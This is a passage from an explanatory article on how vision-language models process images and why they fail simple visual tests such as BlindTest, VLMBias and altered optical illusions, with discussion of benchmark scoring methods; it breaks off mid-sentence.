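# Failures of vision-language models on simple visual tasks, graphs and compositional understanding

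## How vision-language models take in an image, and how their sight is tested

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen are among the best-known families. People use them to ask questions about photographs, receipts, charts and screenshots, and many of these models do well even on college-level diagrams. Since 2022, researchers have also collected many visual tasks that people find easy and the models often get wrong, such as telling whether two circles touch, reading a graph of a few dots joined by lines, or matching an image to one of two captions that use the same words in a different order. Some of this research only measures the failures, while some also examines the models' internals to find the cause. To follow this research, it helps to know how a language model takes in an image.

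### From pixels to an answer

Most vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, as Liu, Kamath and colleagues explain in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025). For example, a model might be given a 384-by-384-pixel picture of two black circles with a narrow gap between them and asked, "Do the circles touch?"

The encoder first cuts the picture into small squares called patches. If a patch is 14 pixels wide, 27 of them fit along each side with a few pixels to spare, giving 729 patches. Each patch contains 196 pixels with three colour values apiece. The encoder turns those 588 numbers into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a code for the patch's position. The vectors then pass through many layers of self-attention, where each patch's vector draws information from all the others, more from some than from others. After these layers,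 the vector for a patch on the rim of the left circle also contains some information about its neighbours and the scene as a whole. Nothing in this procedure marks the gap as important. A gap three pixels wide is about a fifth of a patch's width, and the encoder preserves it only if training has shaped it to keep such small details.

The connector, usually a very small network, converts the patch vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. A language model first turns each word or piece of a word into a vector, so an image vector of the right length can take a place in the same sequence, where it is called an image token. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL as placing patch vectors in the language model's context just as it does word vectors. Some models merge neighbouring patches first, so that one image token represents several patches.

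Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole chain as one formula. With x for the image, q for the question and a for the answer, it comes to this:

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

E is the encoder, P the connector, emb the table that turns the question's words into vectors, and f the language model. The semicolon joins the two sequences end to end. The image enters the right-hand side only through P(E(x)), so f has no access to anything in the image that E and P drop. The parts can differ greatly in size. Lee and colleagues joined an encoder of about 400 million parameters to a language model of 743 billion through a connector of 50 million. They trained only the connector, whereas most developers now train the encoder and the language model together on images and text.

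Finally, the language model reads the sequence and writes its answer one token at a time. Each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, a rule known as causal attention. Liu and colleagues point out that, because the picture normally comes first, the model processes the image tokens without using the question, although it can use the image tokens when it processes the question.

### Late fusion and early fusion

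Researchers call this arrangement late fusion. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) explain that the model extracts visual features without considering the question, then feeds them to the language model. The features will surely include two black circles, but they may not include the gap between them. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspected that models would have particular trouble with the exact size and position of a shape on a white canvas, because people rarely describe such details and encoders learn mostly from natural images.

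Early fusion has no separate image encoder. One network processes image patches and words together from its first layer, and almost the only image-specific part is a linear layer that turns patches into vectors. Shukor, Fini and colleagues trained 457 models to compare designs in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) and found no inherent advantage for late fusion when all parts of the model are trained from scratch.

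Early fusion alone does not let the question influence how a model processes an image. If the image comes before the question and the model uses causal attention, the image tokens cannot attend to the question. The order of the inputs therefore matters as much as the architecture. When Liu and colleagues placed a caption or an object's name before the image, the image tokens inside a late-fusion model adapted to that text.

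Labels such as "early fusion" are used inconsistently. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) counts LLaVA, an open model with a separate encoder, as early fusion because its image vectors join the words before the language model's first layer. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement of February 2026 advertises "early text-vision fusion", while Qwen's description of the 9-billion-parameter version lists a "Causal Language Model with Vision Encoder". Whether an encoder finishes processing the image before the question comes into play is a better guide to any model's design than its maker's label.

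### CLIP and the reuse of its encoder

Many developers took their vision encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, instead of training one from scratch. CLIP is a dual encoder and does not generate text. One network turns an image into a vector, another turns a caption into a vector, and the inner product of the two (the sum of their entries multiplied pair by pair) scores how well the image and caption match. *Fusion of Detected Objects in Text for Visual Question Answering* had already described this design in 2019, along with its limitation, which is that image and text are combined only at the end, as two fixed-length vectors.

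CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions by contrastive training, which raises the scores of matching pairs and lowers those of mismatched ones. Each training step takes a batch of pairs, say 1,000, and computes the score s(i, j) of every image i with every caption j. The loss for image i, the quantity that training pushes down, is

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where τ sets how sharply differences in score count. The loss is small when the image's own caption scores well above the other 999. A second term does the same for each caption against all the images.

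Contrastive training rewards only what separates the right caption from the other captions in the batch. If the others describe a beach, a bicycle and a bowl of soup, the words "dog" and "cat" are enough to pick out "a dog chasing a cat", and which animal is chasing the other makes no difference to the loss. A wrong caption made by slightly changing the right one, such as "a cat chasing a dog", is called a hard negative, and few appear in a batch by chance.

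CLIP's image encoder was attractive to reuse because OpenAI had published it, it had learned from a huge variety of pictures, and its vectors already lined up with language, which leaves the connector less to do. A model for Basque in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) joins CLIP's encoder to an existing language model, with a single linear layer as the connector. Using SigLIP, Google's later variation on CLIP, gave very similar performance. The developers of Qwen2.5-VL first gave their encoder CLIP-style training, then trained all three parts together on questions about images. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) list other ways to train an encoder, including learning from images alone and learning to reconstruct them. They note that, whatever the method, the encoder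 determines which visual information reaches the language model.

### Three places where an answer can go wrong

Suppose the model answers that the two circles touch, and they do not.

The encoder may have produced nearly the same 729 vectors for this picture as it would for one in which the circles meet. In that case, the detail was never encoded, and no language model can recover it. Or the vectors for the two pictures may differ plainly, but the language model's answer does not depend on the difference. This is a failure of readout, the step that turns visual information in the model into an answer. Liu and colleagues looked for such failures by comparing image vectors inside the language model with a simple similarity measure. On some questions, the comparison favoured the right option while the model's written answer was wrong.

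The third possibility is that readout works but the reasoning after it fails. This is unlikely in the two-circle task, which requires little reasoning. It is more likely with a subway map, where a model can list every coloured line correctly and then miscount how many run between two stations.

All three lead to the same wrong answer, which can also have other causes. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, add misread questions, answer-format problems and errors by the grading program. They checked that each of their questions was clear and had a single right answer, and still say that a wrong answer does not isolate perception as the cause. Another possible cause is the language prior, meaning what the model would answer from text and general knowledge alone. Asking the model to describe what it sees is of limited help, because the description also has to pass through readout.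 A false description could mean either that the encoder lost a detail or that the language model failed to use it. A right answer doesn't prove that everything worked either, because the model can be right by guessing or by relying on a prior.

To find the fault, an experimenter has to vary one thing at a time. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, do this for questions that require a fact about something in the picture, such as the year an actor was born. They first test whether the model recognizes the subject by checking that it answers yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. If it passes but still gets the year wrong, they ask again with the name in the question. A right answer this time suggests that the model had stored the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture. They treat the resulting labels as outcomes of particular tests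 and warn against reading them as the true cause of the error.

### What the scores mean

A score on a visual test means little without a baseline. The usual baseline is chance, the score expected from random guessing, which is 50% on a yes-or-no question about two circles and a third when the answer must be 0, 1 or 2. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues compute it this way, treating every task as a choice among a fixed number of answers. This baseline can be too low. If seven questions in ten have the answer "yes", a model that always says yes scores 70% without using the image.

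A text-only baseline tests the same model on the same questions without the images. Lee and colleagues pair every run with this "blind" control and report the difference in scores, which measures how much the image helped. Blind scores can be well above chance because a question and its answer options often give the answer away, and because the question may have been in the model's training data. Test-makers also use a similar check to remove questions that models can answer without the image. Vo and colleagues replaced each image with a white canvas and discarded every question that any of their models could still answer.

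The human baseline means different things in different tests. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expect humans to score 100% on their shapes. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), four people worked through each original question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and a question was kept only if at least three of them solved it. Su and colleagues kept a question only if three out of three adults answered it correctly within 60 seconds, and they report no average human score. Their rule establishes that each question is fair to put to a model, but it doesn't measure how often people in general would get it wrong.

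A linear probe tests whether a model's internal vectors contain a particular piece of information. The researcher runs many pictures through the model, saves the vectors, and trains a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of their numbers with a threshold. If the classifier can tell "touching" from "not touching" on new pictures, the vectors contain that information in an accessible form. The language model may still not use it, and the probe has the advantage of training on labelled examples of exactly this task. A failed probe proves even less, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out. Probing also requires access to the vectors, so outsiders can probe open models but not the commercial ones behind most of the headline scores.

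Models often give different answers to the same question on different attempts, and two measures with confusingly similar names deal with this. pass@k is the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of k attempts. pass^k is the share of cases in which all k attempts are correct. Kelly and colleagues run each question n = 6 times, count the c correct answers, and work out what a random draw of k attempts from the six would give:

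pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. For a single question and k = 4, the two measures come apart quickly:

| Correct attempts out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |

A model that is right half the time can therefore score very high on one measure and very low on the other. pass@k also raises the score a model can get by guessing, since three random guesses on a yes-or-no question include at least one right answer 87.5% of the time. Kelly and colleagues are stricter. They group their questions into families of four close variants, and their strictest score counts a family only if all sixteen attempts across it are correct. A model that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would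 meet that standard for about 85% of families.

Scores also depend on adversarial filtering, in which the test-maker removes questions that current models already answer correctly. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a panel got it wrong at least once in four tries. Su and colleagues also filtered their questions, after human checks, but do not name the models or the threshold they used, so readers can't tell whether the filter hurt some of the ranked models more than others. Filtering keeps a test from becoming too easy as models improve, but the scores no longer reflect everyday performance. If a model solves 95 of 100 counting questions and the test-maker keeps only the other five, that model scores zero. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing their pictures with a program that systematically varies set sizes, gaps and line widths,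 and scoring models on every picture it drew, including the easy ones.

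## The BlindTest results on circles, lines and grids

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues published BlindTest, a set of program-drawn pictures, in July 2024 and revised the paper as late as March 2025. The companies behind the four models in its main table have since released better ones, so the scores are out of date. The errors are still worth studying because their patterns are more informative than the average scores.

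Eye exams inspired BlindTest. The researchers decided against real eye charts, partly because the models might have seen them online and partly because GPT-4o already read them very well. Eye charts show separate symbols with plenty of white space around each, but the researchers expected models to start having trouble when familiar shapes touch, cross or sit inside one another. They built seven tasks to test this.

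### Seven tasks drawn by a program

The line task shows a red line and a blue line running from the left edge of a white canvas to the right. Each line can bend once, in the middle, and a program picks the heights of its three points at random from 12 levels. The lines meet zero, one or two times, and the model has to say how many. The task has 1,800 pictures, with 100 for each combination of the three answers, three image sizes and two line widths.

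The two-circle task uses filled circles of equal size, with a diameter between a seventh and a quarter of the image's width. The distance between their edges runs from minus 25% of the diameter, a clear overlap, to plus 50%, in steps of 5%. Four diameters, sixteen distances and four orientations give 256 pictures at each of three image sizes. The models answer two questions about each picture, whether the circles touch and whether they overlap.

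In the letter task, a red oval surrounds one letter of a string and the model must name that letter. The strings are "Acknowledgement", "Subdermatoglyphic" and the meaningless "tHyUiKaRbNqWeOpXcZvM", which helps show how much a word's familiarity affects the model's answers.

The other four tasks involve counting. Models count:

- five to nine overlapping circles, in two rows like the Olympic rings, and the same with pentagons;
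- two to five squares, each inside the previous one without touching it;
- the rows and columns of grids from 3×3 to 10×10, half of them empty and half with a random English word in every cell;
- the single-coloured paths between two stations on a toy subway map, where one, two or three paths wind away from each station.

Every question comes in two wordings, so that a failure does not hang on one phrase.

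### What the 2024 models scored

The four commercial models averaged 58.07%, against 24% for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 77.84%.

| Task (accuracy in %) | Chance | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line crossings | 33.3 | 41.6 | 66.9 | 43.4 | 75.4 | 56.8 |
| Two circles | 50.0 | 75.9 | 93.6 | 86.5 | 90.8 | 86.7 |
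| Circled letter | 5.8 | 74.2 | 83.3 | 72.1 | 87.9 | 79.4 |
| Overlapping circles | 20.0 | 41.3 | 20.3 | 29.8 | 66.5 | 39.4 |
| Overlapping pentagons | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 1.9 | 77.7 | 31.0 |
| Nested squares | 25.0 | 55.8 | 87.1 | 65.0 | 92.1 | 75.0 |
| Rows and columns | 4.5 | 39.6 | 39.4 | 36.2 | 74.3 | 47.4 |
| Subway paths | 33.3 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 31.1 | 58.2 | 48.9 |
| Average | 24.0 | 50.2 | 58.5 | 45.7 | 77.8 | 58.1 |

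The models' BlindTest scores did not track their results on other benchmarks. GPT-4o beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established vision benchmarks but lost to it on BlindTest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 90.8% of the questions about charts in ChartQA, yet it miscounted the crossings of two lines a quarter of the time. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also tested eight open models. The best, a 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision, averaged 45.92%, about the same as Claude 3 Sonnet.

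The chance column makes the models look better than they were on the two-circle task. "Yes" is the right answer at only six of the sixteen distances when the question is whether the circles touch, and at five when it is whether they overlap. A model that always answered "No" would therefore score about 66%, and GPT-4o scored only ten points higher. On the counting tasks, a model can answer with any number, so it can fall well below chance. Claude 3 Sonnet did so on the pentagons, where it tended to undercount. Five of the eight open models scored exactly 20.00% on overlapping circles, which is the score a model would get by answering "5" every time.

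### Where the errors fall

One of the smallest images in the two-circle task is 384 pixels wide, and each circle is a quarter of that width, or 96 pixels. A gap of 5% of the diameter is then 4.8 pixels, about a third of the width of a 14-pixel patch. People can see this gap. Across all image sizes, when the gap was 5% of the diameter, GPT-4o was right 18% of the time, Claude 3 Sonnet 32%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 70% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82%.

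Guessing on a yes-or-no question would give a score of about 50%, so GPT-4o's 18% suggests that it was mostly answering that the circles touched or overlapped. It often did the same at wider gaps, scoring 34% at a gap of 10% and 51% at 15%. This tendency also made it right 97% of the time when the circles did overlap slightly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer that the circles were separate. It was perfect at gaps of 15% and above but recognized only 64% of the smallest overlaps. The models' scores therefore differ partly because they favour different answers when a picture is hard to judge.

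Some errors may also come partly from language. When the distance between the circles is exactly zero, they touch without overlapping, so the right answer is "Yes" to whether they touch and "No" to whether they overlap. A model that treats "touching" and "overlapping" as synonyms would get half of these questions right, which is close to GPT-4o's 48%.

Larger images did not consistently improve accuracy on the task, which suggests that a shortage of pixels was not the only problem. In the 1,155-pixel version of the example, the gap is about 14 pixels, a full patch. But between the smallest images and the largest, GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from about 73% to 77%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 94% to 90%. This is not a perfect test, because a commercial model may shrink a large image before encoding it. The orientation of the pair of circles mattered more. In the largest images, GPT-4o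 got 91% right with one circle above the other and 71% when they lay on a diagonal.

Some models also did worse on the line task when the lines were close together. When the lines were less than two grid cells apart on average, Gemini 1.5 Pro counted the crossings correctly 38% of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet 19%. Both were perfect at the widest separation. GPT-4o showed no such trend, although Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues describe it as a general tendency. GPT-4o was right about 30% of the time at both the narrowest and widest separations, slightly worse than random guessing.

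In the letter task, all four models could spell out the whole string with the oval drawn on it, but they often named a letter next to the circled one. When the oval was around the "m" of "Acknowledgement", Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "e" 21% of the time. Sometimes a model read the oval and the letter as a single character, such as "@" for a circled "a" or "©" for a circled "c".

Many of the errors in counting overlapping circles came from a bias towards answering "5". Gemini 1.5 Pro was always correct when there were five circles but never when there were six. On pictures with six to nine circles, "5" made up 99.74% of its answers. The paper's main text calls this a share of the wrong answers, but the appendix table gives it as a share of all answers, which works out at 383 of 384. The one exception was a correct count of nine. On pentagons, only 10.94% of its answers were "5". Rahmanzadehgervi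 and colleagues conclude that the model was answering from its familiarity with the Olympic logo. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed much less of this bias, at 14% and 16%.

Average accuracy can hide a model's tendency to favor a particular answer. GPT-4o averages 56% on nested squares, but it scores 88% on two squares, 35% on three, 20% on four and 80% on five. Five squares should not be much easier to count than three, so the high score on five may reflect a tendency to answer "5" when the model fails to count correctly.

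Models counted the rows and columns of grids much more accurately when each cell contained a word. Average accuracy rose from 34.37% on empty grids to 60.33% on filled ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 59.84% to 88.68%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted the columns correctly in every filled grid, so all its remaining errors were in counting rows. The researchers suggest that filled grids are more familiar to the models because tables in documents are rarely empty. The cells of an empty grid also look alike, so the words may help more directly by giving the models something distinct to read and count in each cell.

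### More space between the shapes

Crowding could explain these failures, but so could badly worded questions or the models' inability to count to nine in any picture. To separate these possibilities, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues redrew the pictures with more space and kept the same questions.

With three spaces between neighbouring letters, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on the letter task rose from 72% to 92%, GPT-4o's from 74% to 87% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 88% to 95%. The researchers also moved the overlapping circles and pentagons apart step by step until a wide gap separated them.

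| Accuracy in % | Circles, overlapping | Circles, far apart | Pentagons, overlapping | Pentagons, far apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 | 66 | 20 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20 | 51 | 24 | 67 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 30 | 96 | 2 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66 | 100 | 78 | 100 |

This is strong evidence that crowding caused the two Claude models' errors. They answered the same questions about the same numbers of shapes almost perfectly once the shapes were apart, so neither the wording nor an inability to count can explain their original mistakes. The control rules out much less for the other two models. GPT-4o still miscounted the circles in a third of the pictures where they were well separated, and Gemini 1.5 Pro in half, so crowding cannot be their only problem. The researchers again attribute Gemini's errors to a tendency to answer "five".

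Moving the circles apart also makes them look less like the Olympic rings, which could explain part of the gain on circles. But no famous logo consists of overlapping pentagons, and Claude 3 Sonnet gained 91 points on those, so I think most of its gain came from the space itself.

Fewer turns in the subway paths helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet by almost 30 points and GPT-4o by only two.

A crowded picture could be harder for the vision encoder to encode or harder for the language model to read out from the encoding, and the control does not distinguish between the two. The versions of LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters use the same vision encoder, but they scored 8% and 46% respectively on the letter task with normal spacing, which hints that the difficulty is in the readout.

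### Longer reasoning and other prompts

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested two early reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and both scored lower on average than their ordinary counterparts. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking averaged 71.59%, against 72.75% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. QVQ, an open reasoning model from Qwen, averaged 42.48%, almost 12 points below Qwen2-VL.

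The two Gemini models nearly tied overall but differed widely on individual tasks. The thinking version was 13 points better on pentagons and 7 points better on the two-circle task, but about 8 points worse on line crossings, circled letters and overlapping circles. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with reasoning, because the two are separate models.

In two examples, the written reasoning was orderly but started from a wrong account of the picture and never corrected it, which may be why reasoning helped so little. Given a picture of eight overlapping circles, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking wrote that there were seven, then counted again and got the same number. On a subway map, it followed the red line from station C to station A turn by turn, then wrongly stated that no other line left C and answered one instead of two.

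Other prompts did not improve accuracy on the two-circle task. GPT-4o dropped from 73% to 66% when it had to describe the image in detail before answering, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 92% to 78% when it received two solved examples.

### Were the models blind?

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the paper's title and framing on his blog on 10 July 2024. The paper's first version compared the models' vision, at best, to that of "a person with myopia seeing fine details as blurry", and at worst to that of an intelligent blind person making educated guesses. Willison found the failures interesting and useful to know about. But he argued that weaknesses in geometry and counting are no reason to call vision models "blind" in general, just as being unable to count the letters in a word does not make language models useless.

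The paper's results support him. A blind guesser would not name the circled letter four times out of five, or do better when the shapes are farther apart. Myopia is a better comparison, because many errors occur where shapes are close together. But enlarging the pictures, which would help a short-sighted person, did little for most of the models. Blur is also a poor explanation for the effect of words in a grid, because the words add detail without making the lines clearer.

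In the December 2024 conference version, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues blamed the failures on the conversion of pictures into image tokens. In the March 2025 revision, they kept the title but used the subtitle "Failing to translate detailed visual features into words", which places the fault in the later step of reading the answer out of the image features. They based this on two small open models, where linear probes could recover the answers to the circle and line tasks almost perfectly from the image vectors.

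The revision also still attributes the failures to late fusion, in which the encoder processes the image without access to the question. This fits poorly with the other explanation, because if the vectors already contain the gap between the circles, the encoder did not need the question to find it. The phrase "into words" is also a little narrow, since when the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to redraw some of the pictures in code, it often got the number of crossings or shapes wrong too.

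### From 58% to 97%

By early 2026, at least one family of models had nearly solved BlindTest. Qwen lists scores between 96.7% and 97.0% for three Qwen3.5 models. In the same table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 85.5%, the earlier Qwen3-VL-235B 79.5% and GPT-5-mini 75.8%, slightly less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in the original paper. Qwen gives one figure per model and no breakdown by task, so a difference of a point or two from the original results may come from the averaging. (Counting every picture equally, instead of every task, would lift Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 78% to about 80%.)

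Later scores are similar. Qwen reports 97.0% for Qwen3.6-27B and 87.2% for Google's Gemma 4 31B. It dropped BlindTest from its results for Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, presumably because models had so little room left to improve. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still reprints older answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the two Claude models as evidence that "advanced models fail on very basic visual tests", without newer scores beside them.

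It is harder to say what the Qwen models learned. They may have become better at picking out fine spatial detail in any picture, or they may have trained on pictures much like these. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues published the code that draws BlindTest, so any developer can generate as many labelled examples as it wants. Qwen credits the generation's progress to early-fusion training and reinforcement learning, among other things, and its model card doesn't list the training images. Larger size doesn't explain the improvement, since a 27-billion-parameter model beat its 235-billion-parameter predecessor by 17 points.

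Fine-tuning a model on the kind of pictures used in a test can raise its score, but it can also fail. In *VisRes Bench* (2025), a test of visual reasoning, fine-tuning on the same tasks raised the score of a model that had been at chance (25%) by more than 19 points on average. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues fine-tuned Bunny, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on sets of 10,000 to 100,000 two-circle pictures. The training loss fell almost to zero, yet the best version scored only 37% on the two-circle test. It was right about nearly all the overlapping circles and wrong about most of the separate ones, as if it had learned to answer "Yes".

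*HueManity* (2025) describes a similar failure with characters hidden in dot patterns, like those used to test for colour blindness. After fine-tuning on these patterns, the small model Gemma-3-4B still read none of them. Its score on plain characters fell from 80% to 0%, and it produced plausible two-character strings whatever the image showed. These were small models with narrow training, and a large developer that mixed such pictures into much broader training might well have more success.

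A model can also improve on a task without being trained on it. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned only the language-model part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using ordinary questions about the content of sketches and no examples of rotation. The model's rate of correct positive answers on a rotation test rose from 12.72% to 81.50%, with no loss of accuracy on the negative cases. The test used other sketches from the same collection, so the training had at least exposed the model to the drawing style. The result makes a general improvement in readout a realistic explanation for Qwen's scores, but does not prove it. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers know little about how fine-tuning on one perception task affects others.

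The improvement may not extend equally to other simple tasks. Qwen reports that Qwen3.5-27B scores 97.8% on CountBench, a counting test, but at most 44.6% on BabyVision, a collection of elementary visual tasks.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes a task called line intersection sequencing, which sounds similar to BlindTest's line task. Six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 but no Qwen model, each got all five questions wrong, while the human participants got all five right. Five questions is a small sample, but thirty wrong answers in a row are hard to attribute to bad luck.

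A high BlindTest score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can handle simple drawings in general. This doesn't show that Qwen was trained on copies of the test, because the newer tasks are harder and a model could make real progress and still fail them. Changing BlindTest's own pictures slightly would be more informative, with hexagons instead of pentagons, twelve circles instead of nine, or gaps of 2%. A model that had become better at seeing such details should keep most of its 97%, while one that had learned the quirks of the drawing program should lose much of it.

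## VLMBias and the pull of what the model expects

A side finding of BlindTest was that Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to count five circles in anything resembling the Olympic rings. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), who include two of BlindTest's makers, built a test called VLMBias around errors of this kind. They took familiar things, altered one countable detail in each, and asked models to count it. Examples include dogs with five legs, Adidas logos with four stripes and Sudoku boards with an extra row.

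### An extra leg

For the animal pictures, OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known animals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The researchers kept 91 animals on which the extra leg was clear, 23 of them three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They made the altered logos in much the same way, and wrote code to draw flags, chess positions and game boards with one element changed. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Earlier tests often put the misleading idea into the question, which left it unclear whether the picture or the wording had misled the model.

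Two of the seven parts work differently. One consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, half of them in their classic form and half altered so that the well-known answer is wrong. The other uses grids in which the number of dots or strokes follows a regular pattern in every cell but one. No model can have memorized these grids, so any expectation has to come from the neighbouring cells.

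The researchers first showed five models a set of unaltered pictures, and all five answered every question correctly. On the test itself, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy.

| Part of VLMBias (mean of five models, in %) | Accuracy | Familiar answer, share of all answers | Familiar answer, share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12 | 94.14 | 96 |
| Logos | 6.13 | 92.99 | 99 |
| Flags | 9.25 | 88.92 | 98 |
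| Chess pieces | 26.25 | 67.92 | 92 |
| Game boards | 2.26 | 93.45 | 96 |
| Optical illusions | 50.87 | 49.05 | 100 |
| Patterned grids | 22.44 | 43.45 | 56 |
| Average | 17.05 | 75.70 | 91 |

The last column divides the share of familiar answers by the share of wrong answers, which the researchers do only for the grids. About nine in ten errors were the familiar answer. The illusions are weak evidence that models favor the familiar answer, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. They also raise the average accuracy, which is 11% without them, because guessing gets half of them right.

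Asking the models to double-check raised their average accuracy by only 2.70 points, to 19.75%. Telling them not to assume anything from prior knowledge added 1.87 points. Writing the subject's name above the picture, for example "Adidas", lowered accuracy by 4.49 points. The models also tended to repeat their errors. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five times on each question, the models gave their most common answer 93% of the time, and at least one of the five answers was right on only 27% of the questions.

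Sixteen participants who saw each picture for two seconds counted the legs correctly on 94% of the altered animals. They chose from a list of answers, while the models had to supply a number, but that difference can hardly explain the gap of more than 90 points. Another group, who saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, got 50% right and gave the animal's usual number of legs about a third of the time, so people also fall back on what they expect when they cannot look properly.

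GPT-5, released after the main experiments, scored 30.72%. Much of the gain came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%. It scored only 4.76% on animals.

### SABRE and the effect of its filter

In August 2026, Lan, Sun and colleagues reported in *SABRE* that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3% on VLMBias. This figure may not be strictly comparable with the counting scores above, because they list both counting and yes-or-no questions for VLMBias. SABRE is a procedure for making new tests of this kind as the old ones become too easy for models. The researchers used it to build SABRE-Prior, on which the same model scored 22.3%.

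A test-maker describes the desired conflict in ordinary prose. GPT-5.4 turns the description into detailed specifications, each with a question and a reference answer, and image generators produce the pictures. Gemini 3.5 Flash then tries to answer the questions. The procedure discards every case Gemini gets right and passes the rest to human reviewers, who reject invalid cases and fix faulty pictures or answers.

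The two scores therefore measure different things. The VLMBias score estimates how often Gemini is right about an altered picture. The SABRE-Prior score is closer to a conditional probability:

P(right on the second attempt | wrong on the first)

Adversarial filtering like this pushes the score of the model used as the filter towards zero. Gemini still scored above zero, perhaps because reviewers changed some cases after the filtering or because the model answered differently the second time. With cases filtered this way, the fall from 60.3% to 22.3% doesn't measure how often Gemini follows its expectations in general.

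The other five models provide better evidence because the filter did not use them. They scored between 17.8% (Grok-4.3) and 31.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6), and two of them did worse than Gemini. The cases are therefore hard for more than one model, although they were selected for being hard for Gemini, and models may share weaknesses. The test conditions were also severe, with extended reasoning switched off where the settings allowed it and most models limited to answers of 8 to 16 tokens.

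SABRE-Prior's average also combines four quite different tasks. The task most similar to VLMBias uses pictures of objects such as a five-legged chair, and Gemini got 26% of these right. In another, the questions are about things the picture doesn't show, such as the contents of a closed box, so the right answer is always "unknown". This tests whether a model will say it can't tell more than it tests vision. Gemini answered "unknown" 11% of the time and Claude 58%.

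A third task replaces an expected object in a picture with an odd one. In one warehouse picture, for example, a bagel replaces a roll of tape. Models answer four yes-or-no questions about the pictures before and after the change, and a case counts only if all four answers are right. Gemini scored 0%. It recognized the new object in 86% of the edited pictures, but never answered that the old one was gone. The filter favours cases with an error somewhere, which may explain much of the 0% score but can't explain the 86%.

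The fourth task gives familiar objects strange materials, such as fur on a ceramic mug. Gemini scored 52% there under the same four-answer rule.

To test whether the artificial pictures caused the errors, Lan and colleagues edited 20 real photographs so that familiar objects had the wrong number of parts. Gemini counted correctly in six of them (30%), close to its 26% on generated pictures, but the sample is very small.

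### Illusions with the wrong textbook answer

VLMBias's scores cannot show whether models fail on altered illusions because the originals are famous, since the altered versions may be hard for other reasons. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two discs of equal size look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles the other. A model that calls them equal may have compared the discs, or it may have recognized the illusion and recalled the textbook answer. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, made one disc larger, so the textbook answer was wrong. They also made control versions of the original and altered pictures without the surrounding circles. If a model detects the size difference in the control but not in the illusion, its error is unlikely to come from an inability to see the difference.

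They did this for 27 classic illusions of size, colour and orientation, with ten strengths of alteration. They put each question in two opposite forms, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" Polarity-Flip Consistency is the share of pairs in which the model gives opposite answers to the two forms. Only the question changes, not the picture, so a model can score well without seeing anything correctly. GPT-5 gave opposite answers in 92.32% of pairs, but both answers were right in only 61.24% of pairs and both were wrong in 31.08%.

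Whether the answer changes with the picture shows up in the accuracy figures. The researchers count a picture as correct only if both answers are right, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. They then compare the fall in accuracy A on illusions with the fall on controls:

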